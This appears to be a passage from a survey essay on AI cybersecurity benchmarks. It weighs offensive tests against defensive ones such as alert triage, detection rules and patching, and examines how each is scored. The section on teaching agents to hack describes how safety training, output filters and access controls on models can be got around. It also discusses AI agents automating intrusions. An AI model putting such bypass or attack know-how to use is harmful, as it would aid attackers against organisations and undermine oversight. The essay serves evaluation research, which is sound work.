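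Researchers also have an interest, though a milder one, because anyone who introduces a defensive benchmark has a reason to describe the field as empty. Simbian called its April 2026 test the world's first cyber defence benchmark. Seven months earlier, CrowdStrike (2025) and Meta had released CyberSOCEval, an open-source suite for testing models on the work of a security operations centre. *SIR-Bench* (2026) lists CAIBench among tests of offensive exploitation, although CAIBench also includes hands-on defensive work. CrowdStrike's August post doesn't mention CyberSOCEval. The company could fairly answer that the suite still falls short of testing the detection of live intruders in real logs, but public tests of defence already existed.

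#### An objection, and how good the reply is

Attack tests mislead only people who treat them as measures of something other than attack ability. OpenAI runs ExploitBench to learn whether a model can write exploits, and the test measures that reasonably well. CrowdStrike concedes that detection, investigation and threat hunting do not produce "clean binary outcomes" and are hard to benchmark. A badly scored triage test could do more harm than no test, because a company might trust it.

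The reply is that people do mistake attack scores for something else, since most public claims about AI and security draw on them. Difficulty in scoring is also a reason to work on scoring, and CWE-bench already checks repairs automatically. This argument seems persuasive for tasks such as repair, where someone can build an automatic check that others can rerun. It gives less support to CrowdStrike's own remedy. CrowdStrike says that no single public leaderboard can serve every kind of customer, but tests built separately for each kind would give outsiders no common score to examine.

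### The case for testing attack first

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to find out what dangerous things new models can do. In its approach to evaluations, the institute traces its work to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and AI companies recognised the importance of testing the next generation of models, including for potentially harmful capabilities. In a review of its first year, it says it runs evaluations to measure "potentially dangerous AI capabilities". By that standard, a heavy emphasis on attack tasks is a sign that the testers are doing their job.

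The AI Security Institute lists work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI. But helping defenders use a model is separate from assessing how dangerous the model is, and only that assessment requires a test before release.

#### The argument from unequal costs

The argument for this practice is that missing an offensive skill does more harm than missing a defensive one. If testers wrongly conclude that a model can't write working exploits, the developer releases it with weak safeguards, and criminals get a new tool. A developer that has published the model's weights, the files that make it run, cannot take them back. If testers fail to notice that a model is good at triage, security teams start using it some months later than they could have, because vendors with products to sell have a strong incentive to discover the skill themselves.

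Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, doubt that AI inevitably favours attackers, but they list others' reasons for thinking so, which explain why missing an attack capability could be harmful. In this argument, attackers need only one working exploit and can easily retry failed attempts. Defenders have to stop every attack and must avoid breaking the systems they protect. They also take longer to deploy fixes, as with hospitals, which are slow to patch.

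The value of a test is roughly the probability that its result changes a decision, multiplied by the loss that the changed decision avoids. If missing an attack capability causes ten times the loss of missing a defensive one, an attack test is more valuable unless the defensive test is more than ten times as likely to change a decision.

This argument supports testing attack first, but it doesn't justify testing almost nothing else. Each further attack test is less likely to change a decision, especially if it resembles earlier ones, as several of OpenAI's tests on the V8 browser engine do. If a tenth attack test has a 1% chance of changing a decision worth 100 units, its expected value is 1 unit. A first triage test with a 20% chance of changing a decision worth 10 units has an expected value of 2. These numbers are invented, but the triage test would also be worth more under any similar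 pattern of diminishing returns.

The argument also relies on comparing the worst mistake about attack with the mildest mistake about defence. Testers can also overrate a model's defensive skill, and a company that trusts an overrated model with its alert queue may miss an intruder. Overrating a model's attack skill also does harm, because the resulting safeguards can get in defenders' way. In the runs by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 triggered a refusal in only 5 of 93 attempts at purely defensive questions, but those questions were about an attack that had already happened.

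#### Why defenders might need AI that can hack

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, by Terry Yue Zhuo, Yangruibo Ding and colleagues, goes further than the argument from unequal costs. It presents hacking agents as a tool for defence as well as a danger to measure.

Their argument begins with the economics of crime. Sophisticated attacks used to take months of expert work, so criminals either chose a few valuable targets or used generic tools against thousands. Most organisations could assume that nobody would design an attack specially for them. AI agents undermine that assumption because they make each attempt cheap. An attempt is worth making if the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost. If a human attacker's time costs $10,000 per target, a victim worth $5,000 isn't worth attacking even if success is certain. An agent that costs $2 per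 attempt makes a profit from such victims if it succeeds more than once in 2,500 tries. (These figures are illustrative; the paper gives none.) Agents can therefore be dangerous without expert hacking skills.

Cheaper attacks mean that attackers can go after niche software and poorly maintained systems that were never worth the effort, and use them as a way into more important ones. Attackers can also tailor what they do after breaking in. Ransomware became popular partly because it cost too much to work out how best to profit from each victim individually. An agent that can read a company's documents could do that work.

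Zhuo and colleagues argue that controls on the models will not prevent this. Filtering exploits out of training data leaves a model's general ability to reason about code intact. Attackers can get around safety training with clever prompts, or remove it by retraining a model whose weights they have. Output filters that check for harmful messages can miss an attack made up of many steps that each look harmless. Limits on access stop working once a comparable model is freely available.

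If attacks of this kind are coming anyway, defenders need to know how they will happen, and Zhuo and colleagues think only agents able to carry them out can predict this at scale. They propose better benchmarks covering the whole course of an attack. They also want researchers to train agents directly for hacking, whereas most existing agents are general models following an expert's fixed workflow. Finally, they want developers to keep the strongest hacking agents strictly contained in audited simulated networks and use the agents' findings to produce patches, regression tests and purely defensive agents for release.

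Their proposals for benchmarks are less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. They criticise existing tests for omitting stages of an attack such as exploit chaining (combining several flaws) and command and control (directing compromised machines). They also criticise them for omitting root-cause analysis and the detection of vulnerabilities across a whole project, and say that patching tests cover too few kinds of flaw. They want fine-grained categories for both attack and defence. Citing the paper to justify the present imbalance ignores its call for better defensive tests.

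*Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, as saying that models must know about offence to know about defence, and that "You can’t get one without the other."

Schneier's remark can support two claims. The weaker is that attack knowledge is necessary for defence, so a model that does badly on attack tests will also defend badly. The stronger is that a model that does well on attack tests will defend well. A security team would like to infer this, but it doesn't follow from the weaker claim. Even the weaker claim is doubtful for tasks such as triage, which don't involve writing exploits.

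#### Interests and objections

Those who hold this view also have interests, though most don't sell security products. The UK institute exists to identify dangers, so it has a reason to look for them. Developers need attack tests for their release decisions, but a high score also advertises a powerful model. MSSP Alert mentions accusations that Anthropic exaggerated the impact of Claude Mythos Preview ahead of an expected stock-market listing. It offers no evidence for them, and Anthropic lost customers in the short run by restricting the model. Zhuo has also worked on training data for hacking agents, the kind of research the paper recommends.

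The obvious worry about the paper is that teaching agents to hack would arm attackers. Zhuo and colleagues respond that they would contain their agents by restricting access to them. This conflicts with their rejection of access controls as a defence, which rests partly on the risk that restricted models can leak or be replicated. The plan could still work, because a few agents in audited networks are probably easier to contain than a product with millions of users.

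They also consider the possibility that AI agents will be too unreliable for criminals to use much. They reply that phishing kits and exploit frameworks were also unreliable at first, and criminals adopted them because they were cheap. That seems a good reason to prepare, but it is less clear that the resulting defences would help against the intrusions that CrowdStrike worries about. Patches and regression tests do nothing against an attacker who logs in with a stolen password. Agents trained to detect such an intruder might help, but they would need tests of detection.

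### The case for testing the two sides together

A more radical criticism is that separate scores for attack and defence can't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead, even if benchmarks covered both equally. GPT-6 Astra scores 42.4% on ExploitGym and succeeds in 64.2% of attempts on CWE-bench, where it must find and repair flaws that the testers planted in real software. These results don't show that the model is better at defence, because each score depends on how hard the benchmark's makers chose to make the tasks. With a different selection of tasks, either score could have been 20% or 90%.

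An organisation's security depends on how well both its attackers and its defenders perform. If AI doubles the speed of an attack but the defenders detect it in a quarter of the time it used to take, a test of the attacker alone would indicate higher risk even though the organisation was safer than before.

In the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) caution that AI may be helping defenders too and that tests of attack alone omit this "counterbalancing uplift". They say this despite their own alarming results, in which newer models solved challenges that had defeated most human participants who had AI help. They recommend environments with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, partly because models are close to saturating both CTF challenges and networks of passive, vulnerable machines, and a test with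 active defenders would leave room for higher scores.

Balassone and colleagues studied the same question by having AI agents attack and defend identical machines at the same time. They say the claim that AI favours attackers rests largely on models of risk rather than experiments. In their contest, whether defence came out ahead depended on whether patches that broke the service counted as successes, so any single score for defence can mislead.

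They propose three improvements to such tests. The first is to compare both roles under the same conditions and constraints, as they did. The second is to measure how long each side takes as well as whether it succeeds. The third is to add the obstacles of real organisations one at a time, such as patches that need several stages of approval or conflict with other software. This would show which obstacles give attackers an advantage, which neither a CTF nor a triage test can show.

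Abdelnabi and colleagues want a unified framework for testing attack and defence, and describe a possible way to keep its tasks up to date. Agents would look for flaws in the latest versions of real software and patch them, and their discoveries would become tasks for other agents. The tasks would get harder as the agents improved. They acknowledge a risk of circularity, because an agent that writes tests may have the same blind spots as the agent that takes them, and suggest using a variety of models and tools to limit this.

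RAND is a non-profit policy research organisation with no security product to promote, although its call for more sophisticated evaluation is also a call for more research. Alias Robotics, the company behind the contests, has a more direct interest. Balassone and colleagues ran them with the company's agent software, and conclude that defenders urgently need to adopt open-source frameworks of that type. In related matches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues pit the company's own model, alias1, against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. An independent organiser would make such results easier to trust.

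The most serious difficulty is that a contest measures attackers only relative to defenders. Sperisen and colleagues admit that tests with active defenders are more complex and expensive, and that the outcome depends on the defenders' skill. If attacking and defending agents both become ten times more capable, the share of attacks that succeed may not change, so a government could not tell from it whether the attackers had become dangerous. Organisations that had not adopted the new defensive agents would be in much greater danger than the score indicated.

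One reply is to hold one side fixed, for example by testing every new model against the same defensive software with the same settings, so that scores are comparable over time. The fixed defence would become out of date, so testers would occasionally need to introduce a new one and run both for a while. This makes contests a plausible addition to separate tests but not a replacement, because testers still have to know what a model can do against an organisation with no AI defences.

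### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions, and evidence could in principle answer most of them.

**Whether defence can be scored.** Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call success in attack "self-certifying" but say success in repair is not, because a patch that stops one exploit may leave a variant open or disable a useful feature. They think careful checks can solve this for software repair. CrowdStrike is more doubtful about investigation and detection. If those doubts are justified, its complaint about the imbalance is still true, but public benchmarks cannot correct it, and contests have the same problem when their organisers decide what counts as a successful defence.

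Schneier's position gives some reason to expect that attack scores carry over to defence, and Kumar's gives a reason to expect that they don't. If a model's rank on attack tests reliably matched its rank on defensive ones, the shortage of defensive tests would be a minor problem, because attack tests could be used instead. If the ranks differed a lot, security teams would have very little to guide their choice of model. The answer may vary by task. Attackers and defenders both look for vulnerabilities, so attack scores are much more likely to carry over to patching than to alert triage.

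CrowdStrike's accusation of agenda capture implies that a different set of tasks would show a different rate of progress. Someone who only wants a warning about offensive capabilities can accept this, since the trend only has to track the capability that worries them. But they still have to choose which attacks to measure, because a trend in browser exploits may be a poor guide to phishing or to long intrusions that rely on stolen passwords.

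**What success against an undefended target proves.** Sperisen and colleagues think that passive targets are no longer enough. Zhuo and colleagues have a reason to value them, because the victims in their scenario are neglected, unmonitored systems. Both could be right, since a test without defenders may realistically represent an attack on a small company with no security staff but poorly represent an attack on a bank. The practical question is how much active defenders reduce an agent's success, and how much that reduction varies with their skill.

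Developers' safety rules give them a reason to test for dangerous attack capabilities, but no comparable rule requires anyone to establish when a model becomes good enough to run part of a security operations centre. This matters for claims that AI will master attack before defence. If testers measure only attack on each new model, they can see it cross only the attack threshold, even if it reached the defence threshold first.

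## Whether defensive work can be scored reliably

The usual explanation for the imbalance, which CrowdStrike also gives, is that attacks are easier to grade. Grading a triage decision or a detection rule requires knowing which records in a noisy log were hostile, obtaining logs that companies prefer to keep private, and judging how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one intruder.

Academic researchers tend to make only half of the argument that offensive work is easier to score than defensive work. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a test from 80 published web vulnerabilities. Each came with a working exploit and an automatic "verification oracle" to confirm that the exploit had succeeded, so they could grade agents without reading their output. On the defensive side, Wang, Chen and colleagues observe in *SecRespond*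 that security benchmarks mostly compare an answer with a fixed truth, such as a flag or a program's output, and that this method doesn't carry over directly to a test whose product is an open-ended investigation report.

Neither group claims that this difference caused the imbalance. That is an inference about researchers' choices, and its weak point is that an automated check for a successful attack can be easy to run but laborious to build. Liu and colleagues started with 744 candidate vulnerabilities, kept 80, and set up and tested a separate software environment for each one by hand. If defensive tests need a similar amount of preparation, the difficulty of scoring explains less of the gap than it seems to.

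### Questions with fixed answers

The simplest way to score defensive work reliably is to turn it into questions with known answers. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), from Meta and CrowdStrike, consists of multiple-choice questions on malware analysis and threat intelligence. For malware analysis, the model reads a record of what a suspicious program did when run on an isolated machine. For threat intelligence, it reads reports about attackers and their methods.

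*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes two scores for questions that can have several correct options. Exact-match accuracy gives credit only for choosing all the correct options and no others. The Jaccard score gives partial credit, equal to the number of options that appear in both the model's answer and the correct answer divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct options are A and C and the model picks A, C and D, it gets 0 on exact match and 2/3 on Jaccard. Graders could not disagree about either score. The questions are still hard, since the benchmark's makers report that models are far from saturating it. But the questions leave out a large part of an analyst's job, because somebody else has already found the evidence and written out the possible conclusions.

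*ExCyTIn-Bench* gives the agent more to do. It records activity in a controlled section of Microsoft's cloud, links the pieces of evidence in a graph, and generates 7,542 questions from the graph. (The survey's figure of 589 tasks presumably counts a test subset.) The agent has to query the logs to find each answer, often following several links between pieces of evidence, but the question still specifies what to investigate.

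SIABench, the test set from *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, comes closer to triage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that it pairs each alert with a selected recording of network traffic, which the agent inspects with security tools. The agent doesn't have to decide what to look for in the company's other logs.

### Hunting without a question

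The *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, from researchers at Simbian, tests agents without giving them a question to answer. The researchers took 106 recorded attack procedures from a public collection, shifted the times, disguised the names, and combined the recordings into simulated campaigns. The agent searches a database of Windows log records with SQL queries and flags the exact times of the events it considers hostile. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of hostile events on average.

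The paper's abstract confirms most of the figures in the press coverage: 26 campaigns, 75,000 to 135,000 records in each, and no run in which a model found every flag. It doesn't give the number of runs, which The Indian Express reported as 859 and Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* put at more than 880, so the count is best treated as approximate. Both articles refer to eleven models, but the 22 April 2026 version of the abstract covers five, which suggests that Simbian tested more models than that version reported.

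Simbian announced a much higher figure for the same model, an average of 46% of attack evidence per tactic (the ATT&CK catalogue's term for an attacker's goal at one stage, such as gaining privileges). Both figures can be true if one stage produces thousands of records and the others only a few. An agent that finds half the records in each small stage and almost none in the large one will score well on the average across stages and badly on the total. Kumar told The Indian Express that the model found 44 or 45 things out of 100, which fits only the average across stages.

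Neither figure shows whether the agent would have noticed the intruder. The Indian Express reports that Claude Opus 4.6 saw 159 hostile events on average and flagged 113 of them. A team that received 113 correct flags would surely know it had an intruder, even if they were only about 4% of the evidence, unless they were buried among false ones. Simbian's pass mark doesn't rule that out, because it requires a model to find at least half of the hostile events in every tactic but sets no limit on false alarms. By that definition alone, an agent that flagged every record would pass.

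The answer key may also be incomplete. Simbian derived it from Sigma rules, which are detection rules in a widely used open format. This allows automatic grading, but threat hunting is meant to find intruders that the rules miss, and the key may not count an event as hostile if no rule describes it. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found Sigma rules for only 60 of 193 ATT&CK patterns. The gap may be smaller for the procedures Simbian used. Even a partial key can show that models miss obvious things, but it is a poor basis for crediting a model that notices something new.

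### Why one success rate misdescribes triage

In a staged attack, the tester knows which events are hostile, so each triage decision is either right or wrong. Combining those decisions into an overall score is harder. Suppose a log contains 100,000 events, of which 1,000 (1%) are hostile, and three hypothetical systems sort them.

| System | Hostile events found | False alarms | Precision | Correct decisions |
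|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses everything | 0 | 0 | – | 99.0% |
| Flags freely | 900 | 1,980 | 31% | 97.9% |
| Flags sparingly | 600 | 99 | 86% | 99.5% |

Recall is the share of hostile events that a system finds, which is 90% for the second system and 60% for the third. Precision is the share of flagged events that are hostile. The system that does nothing makes a higher share of correct decisions than the second system, because it is right about all 99,000 harmless events.

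Precision and recall still don't determine which of the other two systems is better. If an analyst needs five minutes for each flagged event, the second system creates 240 hours of work and the third creates 58. The third also misses 400 hostile events. That hardly matters if all 1,000 came from one intruder, but it matters a great deal if they came from hundreds of separate attacks. A team with three analysts could reasonably choose differently from a team with thirty.

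The 1% assumption is not extreme. The Indian Express puts the hostile share of Simbian's logs at 1–5%. Tsegai and colleagues describe security teams that process tens of thousands of alerts a day and confirm a negligible fraction of them as compromises.

ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, reports how often agents wrongly dismiss alerts and how often they wrongly escalate them. The team replayed four days of recorded logs containing a staged attack through Wazuh, software that collects logs and raises alerts, and gave agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts one at a time. For each alert, the agent searched the logs and chose to dismiss or escalate it. 225 of the alerts belonged to the attack, and agents built in five common ways missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of these. The team then built AIDA, a system in which one agent has to challenge another's proposed verdict before a third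 decides, and it missed 3.1%.

Because the researchers could check the verdicts, they could also trace some errors to their causes. When searches turned up no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result shows only that one search found nothing. Asking an agent to review its own decision usually made the results worse. One such method corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

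AIDA's published scores imply about 12 false alarms among the 1,022 harmless alerts and a precision of about 95%. But 18% of the alerts in this sample were hostile. With the same error rates on the 100,000 events above, AIDA would find 969 hostile events and raise about 1,160 false alarms. Its precision would fall to 45% because there would be far more harmless events to misclassify.

Tsegai and colleagues summarise performance with F1, which combines precision and recall and counts a missed attack as heavily as a false alarm. That weighting fits poorly with their own account of triage, in which a dismissed alert may never get another look while a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time. F1 also hides a peculiarity of the sample, in which two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that escalated everything from those two rules and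 dismissed the rest would score 0.989, against AIDA's 0.958, without investigating anything. The agents' results still have some value, because nobody would know in advance which two rules to pick, but they mostly concern noisy scanning from outside. Only two of the alerts came from the attacker gaining higher privileges.

The same arithmetic applies to finding flaws in code. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, who are promoting their own security models, tested six general-purpose models on equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions. The models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the safe ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 92.3% of the vulnerable functions and flagged 43.1% of the safe ones, so roughly two in three of its warnings would be right on an evenly split set. At the same rates, about one warning in 50 would be right in a codebase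 where one function in 100 is vulnerable.

### Detection rules

A detection rule is harder to score than a triage decision because its value depends on logs that don't exist yet. Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to score detection rules in *CTI-REALM*, a Microsoft benchmark. They drew on 37 public threat reports and detection references, carried out the attacks on real Linux machines and cloud systems, and recorded the logs. The agent gets an objective, such as detecting the misuse of a Linux command that schedules tasks. It must find the relevant report, explore the logs, test queries, and submit both a Sigma rule and a working query.

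The quality of the detection accounts for 65% of the score. An automatic grader compares every row that the query returns with patterns that identify the attack, and computes F1 from the matches. GPT-5-Mini, acting as a judge, grades the Sigma rule. The remaining 35% is for steps along the way:

- choosing a relevant threat report (12.5%)
- looking in the right log tables (10%)
- naming the right ATT&CK techniques (7.5%)
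- running at least two successful queries (5%)

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 16 model configurations across 50 tasks, at 0.637 out of 1, and o4-mini scored lowest, at 0.360. Models averaged 0.585 on Linux tasks and 0.282 on cloud tasks, all of which involved multi-step attacks.

The weights affect the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 0.624, ahead of GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) with 0.572. On the detection part alone, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher, with 0.346 out of a possible 0.65 against 0.337. Credit for intermediate steps helps a developer who wants to train a model or find out where it fails. The detection score is more useful to a security team that only wants working rules.

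The patterns cover the traces that the benchmark's makers expected, so a query that caught the same attack by another sign could lose marks. Security researchers reviewed a sample of the judge's gradings and agreed with them. Chakraborty and colleagues also had the judge weight a Sigma rule's specificity three times as heavily as its syntactic validity. That weighting seems right, since Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) found in *Sigma-Hunter* that several general-purpose models wrote well-formed rules with weak detection logic, and concluded that valid syntax is a weak proxy for quality.

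The larger gap is that each log source in *CTI-REALM* covers only one to three days, including harmless background activity. A rule could look perfect on these logs and still fire hundreds of times whenever the accounts department closes its books at the end of the month. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reproduce the volume of logs in a working SOC or test for anomalies over long periods. The benchmark therefore measures well whether a rule catches the staged attack, but only roughly how many false alarms it would raise. Teams often decide whether to keep a rule switched on based on its false alarms.

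Better background data is hard to get. Elastic, which sells log-search and security software, describes real telemetry as "noisy, sensitive, and non-reproducible" and generates synthetic data for its own tests. Synthetic logs solve the privacy problem and allow every model to be tested under identical conditions, but they contain only the unusual events that someone thought to include.

### Reports, plans and decisions

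In *SecRespond*, Wang and colleagues grade open-ended reports by breaking them into small pieces. The agent receives a frozen copy of a compromised machine's disk, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. Between 30% and 40% of the attacker's actions triggered alerts, and the rest left only traces. The agent has to report what happened and write a repair plan. Security experts prepared 280 checkpoints, each tied to particular evidence, across ten machines. A judge marks each checkpoint out of 3 for detection and out of 2 for the plan.

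Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average of the 23 models, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% for detection and 36.0% for planning. Agents often recommended the obvious fix, such as deleting a malicious file, but left out the follow-up, such as changing a leaked password. No model found and fixed everything on any machine.

The judges are language models, which is a known weakness. *SIR-Bench* cites research in which such judges gave different scores to identical inputs, and warns that they may accept a restatement of the alert as an investigation. It therefore has the judge assume that no investigation took place until the report offers concrete evidence. The checkpoints in *SecRespond* should help similarly, because the judge looks for a specific fact instead of forming a general impression. Wang and colleagues also averaged the marks of three judges, one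 of which was Claude Opus 4.7, the top-scoring model on the benchmark. Averaging limits any favouritism but may not remove it.

The way Wang and colleagues scored refusals had a larger effect on which model came first. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt on one machine, and they averaged its scores over the other nine. Counting the refused machine as zero would have lowered its overall average from 72.4% to about 65% and moved it from first place to seventh. Both methods are defensible, since excluding the machine gives a better measure of the model's ability, while counting it as zero better reflects what a customer would get.

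In this test, a judge only reads the plans, and nobody carries them out. A stronger check would restore the compromised machine, run the proposed commands, restart it, and see whether the malware came back and the website still worked. This would score the plans automatically, in much the same way as attack tests are scored. It seems feasible because Wang and colleagues already include a remediation check when they build each machine.

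Scoring for response decisions is cruder. In *StateFence* (2026), a study of how planted evidence can mislead defensive agents, a response passes if it contains at least one action from an approved list. An agent that proposed both isolating the server and wiping the logs would pass. The paper distinguishes useful responses from safe ones, noting that a relevant response may still delay isolation or suppress an escalation.

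### Patching and secure refactoring

Patching has the best test of success of any defensive task, largely because the test can reuse an attack. The tester runs the original exploit, or the input that crashed the program, against the patched version and checks that it fails, then runs the software's ordinary tests to check that nothing else broke. According to *SecRespond*, Meta's AutoPatchBench checks patches by running them in this way. The task is also hard enough for the results to be informative. *DefenderBench* (2025), which covers attack, defence and general understanding, found that even the leading models of the time still had difficulty detecting and fixing vulnerabilities in code.

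A patch can pass both checks and still leave the software open to a variant of the attack or break an untested feature. More attack variants and better tests reduce both risks, so ordinary engineering work can improve the oracle for patching.

To score secure refactoring, a tester needs evidence that the new code behaves like the old code and that a whole class of weakness is gone, including instances nobody has found yet. The tester can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, but this can't prove that they behave alike, since no general procedure can decide that for two arbitrary programs. The new version should also differ from the old one where the old behaviour was insecure. For example, if a file server let outsiders read files beyond the shared folder, the new version should differ there and nowhere else. Somebody has to specify which differences are allowed.

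Proving that a class of weakness is gone is easy for some classes and very hard for others. At the invented company, the programmers were moving passwords out of the maintenance scripts and into a protected store. A tester could search every script for leftover passwords, then change a password in the store and see whether the backups still ran. A script that still contained the old password would fail. A missing permission check is much harder to rule out because the weakness is something absent from the code, and only someone who knows who should have access can say where a check belongs.

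CWE-bench seems to come nearest to testing refactoring that removes a whole class of vulnerability, since its repairs must leave the software usable. But its makers know where they planted the flaws, and removing those is easier to verify than removing a whole class from code that nobody has fully examined. CyberStrike, a 200-task benchmark from Turing, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, includes 40 tasks on auditing and patching web applications and 48 on tightening access controls. The access-control tasks resemble refactoring in purpose, but the benchmark's published categories don't include refactoring. The repair tests in AutoPatchBench and *DefenderBench* don't measure it directly either, since fixing a vulnerability is a narrower job than restructuring code so that the vulnerability cannot recur.

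### Which tasks have an oracle

| Defensive task | How testers can check it | What the check misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about an attack | Fixed answers | Deciding what to ask | Workable oracle |
| Patching a known flaw | Replayed attack and ordinary software tests | Attack variants, untested features | Workable oracle |
| Alert triage | Labels from a staged attack | The real mix of events and the cost of each error | Workable oracle for single verdicts |
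| Threat hunting | Labels from detection rules | Hostile events that no rule describes | Proxy |
| Writing detection rules | Matches in a few days of logs, plus an AI judge | False alarms over months | Proxy |
| Investigation reports and repair plans | AI judges with checklists | Whether the plan would work | Proxy |
| Secure refactoring | Comparison of old and new code, searches for the weakness | Unknown instances, unspecified behaviour | Parts of an oracle, no established test |
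| Deciding when to remove an intruder | – | – | Neither |

The oracle explanation is therefore partly right, but it fits some kinds of defence much better than others. Defensive tests are not scarce where code supplies the oracle. CyberStrike, which was meant to cover the whole range of security work, classes 120 of its 200 tasks as defensive engineering, which mostly means code that a tester can run. Only 12 tasks involve forensics and incident response, and eight of those concern malware.

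The difficulty of scoring defensive work is a weaker explanation for the coverage of alert triage, where researchers could build a test with hidden labels from public recordings. It is an even weaker reason for not repeating tests on newer models, since Wang and colleagues graded successive releases from several model families against the same checkpoints.

Staging an attack does not produce an answer key for whether to remove an intruder at once or watch for another day, because the right choice depends on what the intruder would have done next and how much the business could stand to lose in the meantime. A tester could run both choices many times against a simulated intruder and compare the damage, but the result would depend on how that intruder behaved. Two experienced responders can disagree about a real case, both with good reasons.

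## Whether attack scores predict defence scores

Attack tests could stand in for the missing defensive ones only if the models that beat others at attacking also beat them at defending. The size of the gap between a model's two scores doesn't affect this. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower on an exploitation test than on a patching test, the attack scores would still predict defence perfectly, because both tests would rank the models in the same order.

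Most studies that tested the same models on both attack and defence tasks focus on the gap between the scores. Some also published enough figures to compare how the models rank on each.

### Exploiting and patching the same flaws

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents as both attackers and defenders of real software. They set up 25 open-source systems containing 40 known flaws. Each flaw had earned the outside researcher who reported it a bug bounty of $10 to $30,485.

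One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where a user could delete another user's project because the code never checked whether the user had the right to do so. Zhang and colleagues set three tasks on systems like this one:

- **Detect.** The agent gets the code, access to the running server and two users' logins. It must find a flaw that nobody has described to it and prove it with a working exploit.
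- **Exploit.** The agent also gets a description of the flaw, the identity of the project to delete, and the program that checks for success.
- **Patch.** The agent must change the code so that the known exploit fails, while tests of server health, logins, registration and ordinary project functions still pass.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI (OpenAI's coding agent) | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
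| Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |

The two commercial coding agents were far better at patching than at exploiting, while the researchers' custom agents were about equally good at both. One reason is that a patch often takes little work. To exploit one bug in Lunary, an attacker has to log in as one user and get a live server to delete another user's project. A successful fix added one condition to one line of code, so that users could delete only their own organisation's projects. The commercial agents are also built for editing code, which probably explains why they beat the custom agents at patching but not at exploiting. Codex CLI refused some tasks, so its exploit score may be too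 low.

Patching was also easier because the researchers supplied a flaw that somebody had already found, and the grader accepted any change that stopped one stored exploit without failing the tests. On the Detect task, where the agent had to find a flaw itself, no agent succeeded on more than two of the 40. Together, the five agents completed patching tasks worth $47,821 in bounties and detection tasks worth $5,855. The Detect scores may be slightly too low, since an agent that found a genuine flaw outside the researchers' set would get credit only if its exploit also made the server fail its health checks.

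In the later CWE-bench, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues don't tell the agent what the weakness is, where it occurs or how many places need fixing. The best agent still succeeded on 67% of first attempts and 79% of tasks within four attempts. CWE-bench uses newer agents and different flaws from BountyBench, so the result doesn't show how much harder BountyBench's patching would be without the help it gives agents. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) avoids contamination by including flaws that were still secret and unpatched when the agents were tested on them. Across its five software environments, whether attackers or defenders did better depended on the environment, the agent and the type of weakness. Some repairs that passed the first check failed against later attacks, so a patching score like Codex CLI's 90% may fall if the attacker can try again.

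BountyBench scored only five agents, too few to show much about rankings. The rank correlation between their exploiting and patching scores is −0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. It is this low because Codex CLI came last at exploiting and first at patching. Among the other four agents, the correlation is 0.8. A single agent with unusual refusals and strong editing tools can therefore make exploiting scores useless for predicting patching scores when they would otherwise appear to be a good predictor.

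### Contests between agents

BountyBench checks a patch against one stored exploit. In an attack/defence contest, an opponent is still trying to get in while the defender works.

Balassone and colleagues ran 23 such matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines, and each team ran one agent to attack the other's machine and one to defend its own. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent started with only the opponent's network address. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and the platform awarded points for capturing flags and for keeping services running.

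| What counts as success | Teams, out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: any access to the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Attack: capturing the first flag | 6 | 13.0% |
| Attack: capturing the flag that needs full control | 1 | 2.2% |
| Defence: at least one patch | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: a patch, with the service fully available throughout | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: the same, with no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

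When any patch counts as a success, defending agents did significantly better than attacking agents that only needed to gain initial access. The lead disappears when the service must also stay up, because defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and broke something.

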